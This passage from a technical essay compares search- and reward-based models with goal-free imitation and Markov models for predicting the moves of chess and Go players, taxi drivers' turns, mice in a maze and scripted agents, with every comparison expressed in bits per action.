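At the best settings, search saves 0.032 bits per move in chess and 0.042 in Go compared with the imitation network. The gain is small, but after about 73 chess moves it offsets the 2.3 bits needed to specify one of the five settings. The position values came from a network that had also learned from human games, so the improvement came from looking ahead rather than from superhuman judgement.

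In Go, c = 10 and c = 1 give the same accuracy but differ by 0.042 bits per move, as much as the entire benefit of search. Part of the difference may come from how Jacob and colleagues calculated the two scores. They based accuracy on how often the search visited each move, but they calculated cross-entropy from the smooth solution to the optimisation problem, because with visit counts an unvisited move would have probability zero and an infinite code length.

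Some weaker programs predict human moves better than the strongest ones do. At c = 0.5, search wins at least 94 per cent of games against the imitation network but needs 0.13 more bits per move to encode human moves in both chess and Go. A planner's win rate therefore doesn't show how closely its play resembles that of people.

Search also helped less with weaker players. For Maia 1500 and players at its level, the best saving was 0.016 bits per move, half the saving at 1900. Search seemed to help more when players had more time to think. It raised Maia 1900's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points when players had three minutes for the whole game, and by 2.2 points when they had 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, though the second figure comes from fewer games. Both patterns fit the idea that search improves predictions more when the players themselves search more.

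Jacob and colleagues studied a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, in which seven players choose their moves at the same time. With λ = 0.1, their program matched the imitation network in both accuracy and cross-entropy while scoring 1.4 times as much against it. The incremental gain was therefore about zero, although the goal made the program much stronger. Search without any pull towards human play scored well but predicted people poorly.

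### Imitation catches up

Search helped less with Allie, which Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained on 91 million games for *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. Without search, it matched 55.7 per cent of human moves, compared with 51.6 per cent for the best-suited version of Maia. Search raised this to 55.9 per cent, or about 1,800 more moves in a test of 884,049. The improvement appeared among players rated 2300 and above. Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean fewer bits, since either accuracy or code length can improve while the other worsens, as happened at c = 1 in chess.

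Search had a much larger effect on Allie's strength. Against opponents rated 2500, the network alone played at a level of 2136. It reached 2528 with a search that ran more simulations on positions where the network predicted a person would think longer.

Maia-3, a network that doesn't use search, has since predicted human moves more accurately than Allie. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that it matches 57.1 per cent of human moves on the same test, with fewer than a quarter of Allie's parameters. Its lead is largest when predicting the moves of strong players, for whom earlier researchers had relied on search to make up for weak imitation.

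Monroe and colleagues also found that past positions help predict moves. A small version of Maia-3 matched 54.0 per cent of moves when given only the current position and 55.4 per cent when also given the previous seven. Apart from a few rules about repetition and castling, the best move in chess doesn't depend on how the position arose, so a planner would gain almost nothing from the earlier positions. They probably help because earlier moves carry information about the player. The effect was strongest at low ratings, where search contributes least.

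Accuracy in predicting the moves of weak and intermediate players seems to level off at around 50 per cent. Monroe and colleagues say this is because these players often make different moves in similar positions, which no model can predict. Strong players are more consistent, but predicting their moves requires more calculation.

### Adding Stockfish to Maia-3

Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested whether search still helps such a strong baseline. Matilda takes Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, has Stockfish score them, and uses a small trained network to adjust their probabilities. It used a 23-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which stayed unchanged throughout. Converted from nats, the results are:

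| Players rated | Maia-3, bits per move | Matilda, bits per move | Saving | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 and above | 1.584 | 1.544 | 0.040 | 62.0% to 62.8% |
| 2800 and above | 1.659 | 1.538 | 0.121 | 60.6% to 63.0% |
| 3000 and above | 1.681 | 1.313 | 0.368 | 61.1% to 68.2% |

Some of the saving comes from Matilda's training on additional games by top players rather than from search. Carlson therefore trained two smaller versions on identical data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. At ratings above 3000, the scores reduced the average code length by 9.6 per cent, or roughly 0.16 bits per move. Between 2800 and 2900, the reduction was 2.3 per cent, or about 0.04 bits. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave nearly the same results up to 3000 and a smaller benefit above that.

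Matilda's improvement below 2800 was around half a per cent. This is weak evidence about how those players think, because blitz games, the fast games that made up most of the data, had no Stockfish scores at that level, so search could not help.

The scores shortened the code mainly when people played Stockfish's top move, which they did in about half of the positions in the paired test. In those positions, the scores shortened the code by 21 per cent when the move Maia-3 rated most likely was sound, and by 41 per cent when it was a serious mistake. When people played some other move, the scores lengthened the code by about 4 per cent. The overall gain therefore depends on strong players finding Stockfish's move often enough to offset the added length when they don't.

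Carlson's experiment with Go counts against the explanation that modern experts have memorised engine moves. Search shortened the code by 1.8 per cent for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before superhuman Go programs existed, and by 2.2 per cent for those from 2025. It made almost no difference for amateur games.

Cheating is a more serious concern, because an engine predicts other engines well. Before filtering, computer accounts and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules supplied 76 to 98 per cent of the data above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, leaving 105 players in the main test at that level. Any undetected cheaters would still inflate the gain from search.

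Maia-3 is also a weaker baseline for the strongest players than its overall accuracy suggests. Its training gave all players rated above 2600 together no more weight than a single 100-point band lower down. Extra data alone did not fix this, since the paired version without Stockfish's scores improved on Maia-3 by only 0.5 per cent. But that version left Maia-3 unchanged and only adjusted its output with a small network, which may have been unable to learn the necessary calculation. A large imitation network trained on many more top games might still capture some of the 0.16 bits.

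## Predicting the actions of drivers, mice and simulated household agents

Taxi drivers and mice, unlike chess players, have no goal set by rules, so an observer has to infer their rewards from recorded actions. Goal-free models learn from the same actions. The comparison is clearest for taxi drivers, because researchers tested inferred rewards and goal-free models on the same 55,725 turns.

### Taxi drivers

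In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) recorded 25 taxi drivers for three months with GPS devices. The recordings cover more than 100,000 miles on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They fitted their models to 80 per cent of the trips and tested them on the rest, counting only intersections where the driver had a choice.

The goal-free models were Markov models, which counted the directions drivers took at each intersection in a given context. One used the last few road segments as context, and another used the region of the map that contained the destination. Too much context made predictions worse because few earlier trips matched it. The destination model took 0.46 bits per turn when the map was divided into four regions and 0.79 when it was divided into four million.

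The reward-based model gives each road segment a negative reward and assumes that drivers usually choose routes with a higher total reward. A route's probability is proportional to exp(total reward), and a turn's probability is the combined probability of the routes that start with it. Fitting adjusts the rewards until the model's expected mileage on each type of road and expected number of each type of turn match the drivers' totals. The method is called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning because the fitted distribution is the most random of all the distributions over routes that match these totals.

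| Model | Turns predicted correctly | Bits per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 46.4% | 1.13 |
| Best Markov model | 86.2% | 0.46 |
| Inferred reward | 91.0% | 0.35 |
| Inferred reward, with time of day and traffic | 93.2% | 0.29 |

(The original log-likelihoods must be in nats. If 78 per cent of the choices were two-way and the rest three-way, uniform guessing would score 46.4 per cent and −0.781 nats, exactly as reported.)

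The inferred reward saves 0.11 bits per turn over the best Markov model, or about 6,400 bits for the whole test. Adding the time of day and traffic reports raises the saving to 0.17 bits per turn, but the Markov models had neither, so 0.11 is the fairer figure.

The difference was larger for whole routes. Given only the start and the destination, the reward-based model predicted at least 90 per cent of the route's distance correctly on 61 per cent of trips, compared with 30 per cent for the Markov model. Predicting the fastest route, with no learning from the drivers, reached that accuracy on 44 per cent. This test lowers a Markov model's score more than a code-length comparison would, because one wrong turn can put the rest of the predicted route on the wrong roads.

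### Naming the destination

The reward-based model was given the destination of every trip. Ziebart and colleagues also used 1,881 withheld routes in another test. If these were the same trips, each had about 30 turns, and the reward saves 3.4 bits per trip over the best Markov model. But naming the destination, one of 300,000 road segments, takes 18.2 bits, so an observer who has to state it would need about 15 more bits per trip with the reward-based model than with the Markov model.

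The 18 bits for naming the destination is an upper limit, because taxis go to some places more often than others and common destinations could have shorter codewords. The observer could also average over all destinations instead of naming one. The extra length would then equal the information that the turns give about the destination. This is probably well below 18 bits, because even after 90 per cent of a trip the model's best estimate of the destination was off by 3.3 kilometres on average. It is therefore unclear whether the gain would be positive for an observer who isn't told where the taxi is going.

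Goal-free models can also predict destinations. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who walked between 24 places and wrongly believed some were closed. One baseline ranked the places by how often the pedestrian had gone to each on ten earlier trips. The researchers' network first estimated what the pedestrian wanted and which places the pedestrian believed were open, then predicted the destination from these estimates and the path so far.

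This network did better than one given only the current path, but only about as well as one that learned from the same information about beliefs and desires without having to base its prediction on explicit estimates of them. The advantage of the explicit estimates was that the researchers could edit them. For example, when they marked a place as closed in the pedestrian's estimated beliefs, the predicted probability that the pedestrian was going there fell. All these models predict where a pedestrian is going, so a code for the individual steps would still need a planner.

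### What the taxi reward contains

The reward that predicted turns so well was long, because it had a separate adjustment for each of the 300,000 road segments as well as general terms for types of road and turn. The Markov models also had large tables, and the held-out scores don't include the length of the reward or the tables.

Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009), in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, tested a shorter reward on the same turns, based only on characteristics such as length, speed limit and number of lanes. They used a soft-optimal noise model in which each turn's probability depends on the cheapest route that follows it. They also added two facts about the trip so far: whether the driver had already used a road, and whether it led back to an intersection the driver had already passed. The results, in bits per turn, are:

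| Noise model | Road characteristics only | With a cost for every segment |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest route after each turn | 0.460 | 0.424 |
| The same, with the two facts about the trip | 0.355 | 0.326 |
| All routes together | – | 0.346 |

The shorter reward takes 0.460 bits, the same as the best Markov model. Adding a penalty for every segment saves 0.036 bits, and changing the noise model saves another 0.078. About two thirds of the reported gain over the Markov model therefore seems to depend on how the noise model treats departures from the best route.

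*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) explains the difference with an example of three equally good routes. One leaves the starting point by its own road, and the other two share a road before they split. A model that chooses turn by turn gives the first route probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, while a model that weighs whole routes gives each 1/3. In a test on 7,403 trips, weighing whole routes saved 1.5 bits per trip compared with choosing turn by turn. The test used only 22 road characteristics, so a short reward may do better than the table suggests. However, the test did not include a Markov model.

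The two facts about the trip save about 0.1 bits per turn with either reward, nearly as much as the reported gain over the Markov model. A Markov model could use both facts without a planner. It could also use the direction of the destination, which worked almost as well as a planner in the open room. With such features, a goal-free model might predict turns as well as the planner does.

### Mice in a labyrinth

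In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) left mice alone overnight with access to a dark maze. The maze branches like a tree and has 63 three-way junctions and 64 dead ends. Ten thirsty mice could drink at one of the dead ends, while nine mice that were not thirsty had no reward in the maze. A typical mouse made about 15,000 decisions.

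The researchers fitted goal-free models to 80 per cent of each animal's path and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Bits per decision |
|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 1.585 |
| Four turning biases | about 1.46 |
| Markov chain with a variable context | 1.237 |
| The file compressor bzip2 | about 1.77 |

The best Markov chains used the mouse's current location and about three earlier ones. The file compressor did worse than uniform guessing, so even a reward that predicted nothing could have had a positive gain over it.

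These scores cover only exploration, because Rosenberg and colleagues left out direct walks to the water and to the exit, which they considered fully predictable. A goal predicts these walks best, but an observer must first know that the mouse is on one. A walk from the entrance to the water passes six junctions, and encoding the choices there takes 9.5 bits if all options are treated as equally likely. The thirsty mice began about half of their visits to the maze with such a walk, so encoding whether a visit starts this way takes about 1 bit. The goal would then save about 8.5 bits per walk.

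A table that lists the direction of the water from every junction would predict these walks equally well. Specifying the table takes 100 bits, compared with 6 for specifying which dead end has the water. The goal therefore saves 94 bits, which is less than a hundredth of a bit per decision when averaged over one night.

The mice explored the maze efficiently, but most of that efficiency can be explained without a goal. They needed about 83 visits to dead ends to find half of them, while a random walker needed about 139 and a perfect explorer would need 32. A walk based only on the four turning biases, with no target and memory only of the last turn, was about 87 per cent as efficient as the mice. The biases describe how often a mouse goes forward instead of turning back, alternates left and right turns, and leaves a straight corridor for a side branch.

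Other evidence does favour a goal. Rosenberg and colleagues compared long direct walks to the water with equally long walks to three dead ends in equivalent positions. One mouse made these walks equally often to all four places at first, but after about 35 minutes in the maze, its walks to the water suddenly became five times as frequent. Turning habits that ignore location should have affected walks to all four places alike. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed sudden changes of this kind, though the comparison doesn't measure the effect in bits.

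### Inferred rewards for the same mice

Several groups have since inferred rewards from these recordings. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward as a weighted sum of maps that each give a value to every location. The weights change gradually, for example as a mouse gets thirstier. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map centred on the water and another on the way home. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead models a mouse as switching between separate rewards, and found rewards similar to those maps.

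Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, let both the rewards and the switches between them depend on where the mouse has been. They argue that goal-free models of movement suit actions lasting a few seconds, such as grooming, but may not suit longer stretches that reflect a decision. Testing this would require fitting a goal-free model to the same recordings, but the baselines they describe are special cases of their own reward-based model. The two earlier studies likewise compared their methods with a random policy and other reward-based models.

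*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports more detailed scores on 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. With one reward, its model needs 0.87 nats per action on held-out data (assuming the scores are in nats), compared with 1.39 for uniform guessing among four actions. With three rewards and a neural network to choose between them, it needs 0.65, compared with 0.73 for the method of Ke and colleagues. These figures can't be compared with the 1.237 bits for the Markov chain, which covers only junctions during exploration, where there are three possible actions.

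The figure for one reward is effectively a goal-free score, because the reward can give a separate value to each of the four actions at each of the 127 locations. That is enough to reproduce any table of action probabilities. If the action value Q(s, a) is the logarithm of the table's probability, and the reward is Q(s, a) minus the expected future value, then the soft-optimal policy is exactly the table. The best-fitting reward therefore predicts as well as the observed action frequencies at each location, and it is no shorter than the table.

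The model with three rewards is also equivalent to three tables and a rule for switching between them. Its better score is evidence that the mice switch between activities, but a goal-free model with the same switching rule would score the same. The rewards may still be easier to interpret than the tables, since they separate seeking water, going home and exploring. To save bits, however, a reward has to be more restricted, like the maps that Ashwood and colleagues use, which assign values to locations rather than actions.

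The scores for several rewards have a further problem, because the network that chooses between the rewards receives the mouse's current action as input. Suppose one reward predicts left, another predicts right, and the mouse goes left or right at random with equal probability. The network can always pick the reward that matches the move and so give every move a probability near 1, although any real code needs 1 bit per move. Sheng and colleagues penalise rapid switching, which limits this effect, but the 0.65 nats are still not a code length. The score for a single reward doesn't have this problem, because the network has nothing to choose.

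### Programs as models of behaviour

A computer program can describe behaviour much more briefly than a table. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, most pedestrians wait for the green light and then cross, and an observer can predict this without knowing where they are going.

Their method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might have produced the actions so far. Each program predicts one action at every step, and ROTE allows for departures from that prediction in the same way as the epsilon-greedy code. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule and combines the predictions of the most probable ones.

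A program and a list of the agent's departures from it form a two-part code, but in these tests that code would be longer than a plain list of the actions. In some of them, ROTE had only 20 actions to work from, each with six possible values. Listing them takes 52 bits, enough for six characters of ordinary text, and no useful Python program is that short. ROTE can find a good program from so little evidence because its language model has already learned what such programs usually look like. The code length doesn't include that knowledge, just as the length of a reward-based code doesn't include the planner.

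Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with behavioural cloning, AutoToM, and directly prompting a language model for the next action. AutoToM uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals, then uses inverse planning to find the action they make most likely. The first test used a grid where agents could carry coloured blocks around walls. Ten hand-written programs controlled the agents and produced 1,000 trajectories with 50,000 actions in total. The researchers kept 100 trajectories for testing and trained the cloning network on the other 900.

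ROTE predicted both the next action and longer sequences more accurately than all three rivals. Across all the experiments, its advantage in accuracy was up to 50 per cent. Accuracy isn't code length, but higher accuracy can shorten the code. For example, if there were six possible actions and errors were spread evenly among the other five, raising accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent, a relative increase of 50 per cent, would save 0.46 bits per action.

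The scripted test favours programs because the agents were finite-state machines, which follow fixed rules for moving between a few internal states, and ROTE's prompt instructed its language model to assume this. AutoToM had to explain the same behaviour by beliefs and goals, even when the agent was just scripted to move in an L-shape. Jha and colleagues also checked whether ROTE was merely exploiting repetition. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with how often agents returned to the same state and 0.06 with how often they repeated an action. They call both correlations extremely low, although 0.30 is not negligible. An n-gram model of the agents' actions would have been a more direct test.

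In a test on human behaviour, ten participants acted out the same ten scripts without seeing the code, so their behaviour was probably more script-like than most human behaviour. ROTE was again more accurate than the other methods. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of a recording and predicted the next five. Overall, they were about as accurate as ROTE. ROTE did better on some repetitive scripts, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but people did much better on a clockwise patrol and some goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

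Scripts were less well suited to the household simulator, Partnr, where language models controlled agents that did chores such as finding a plate and cleaning it. Each method had to predict which of 19 tools an agent would use next. ROTE was again the most accurate, and its advantage was clearest on tasks such as cleaning objects or switching things on and off. But its accuracy fell significantly when the researchers forced its programs to be strict finite-state machines. They suggest that traditional inverse planning might suit such situations better.

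### Programs that contain a goal

Some of the scripted agents in the grid used A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm, to reach blocks of a particular colour. The natural Python program for such an agent specifies the colour and calls a search routine, so it is a candidate reward with a planner.

Jha and colleagues give an example from the household simulator that shows how little separates a goal from a script. When a robot picks up a toy, ROTE can't yet distinguish the goal of tidying the bedroom from that of putting toys on chairs in the living room. Once the robot places the toy on a chair, the "bringing toys to chairs" script becomes the most probable. The researchers use both "goal" and "script" for the same hypothesis, and the choice of word doesn't affect the prediction.

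ROTE's lead over AutoToM is weak evidence against explaining behaviour by goals. ROTE's programs are written in Python, which can express any planner, so they can include reward-based codes, just as an ideal compressor can. ROTE can use a goal when that helps and a fixed routine when it doesn't, while AutoToM always explains actions through beliefs and goals.

To build a goal-free baseline from programs, an observer would have to restrict the programming language. If the language has a built-in function for finding shortest paths, a program can send the agent to the pink block just by naming the block. Without that function, the program must either contain its own search or store the moves. Running the same method with and without search routines would show how much the search contributes. The difference should be close to zero for an agent that moves up if possible and otherwise down, but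 for one that fetches pink blocks it should grow with the number of different layouts in the record, because stored moves are of little use in a new layout.

Even then, some programs would be hard to classify. For example, "Move towards the pink block" has a target but involves no search, like the rule for following the exit's direction in the open room.
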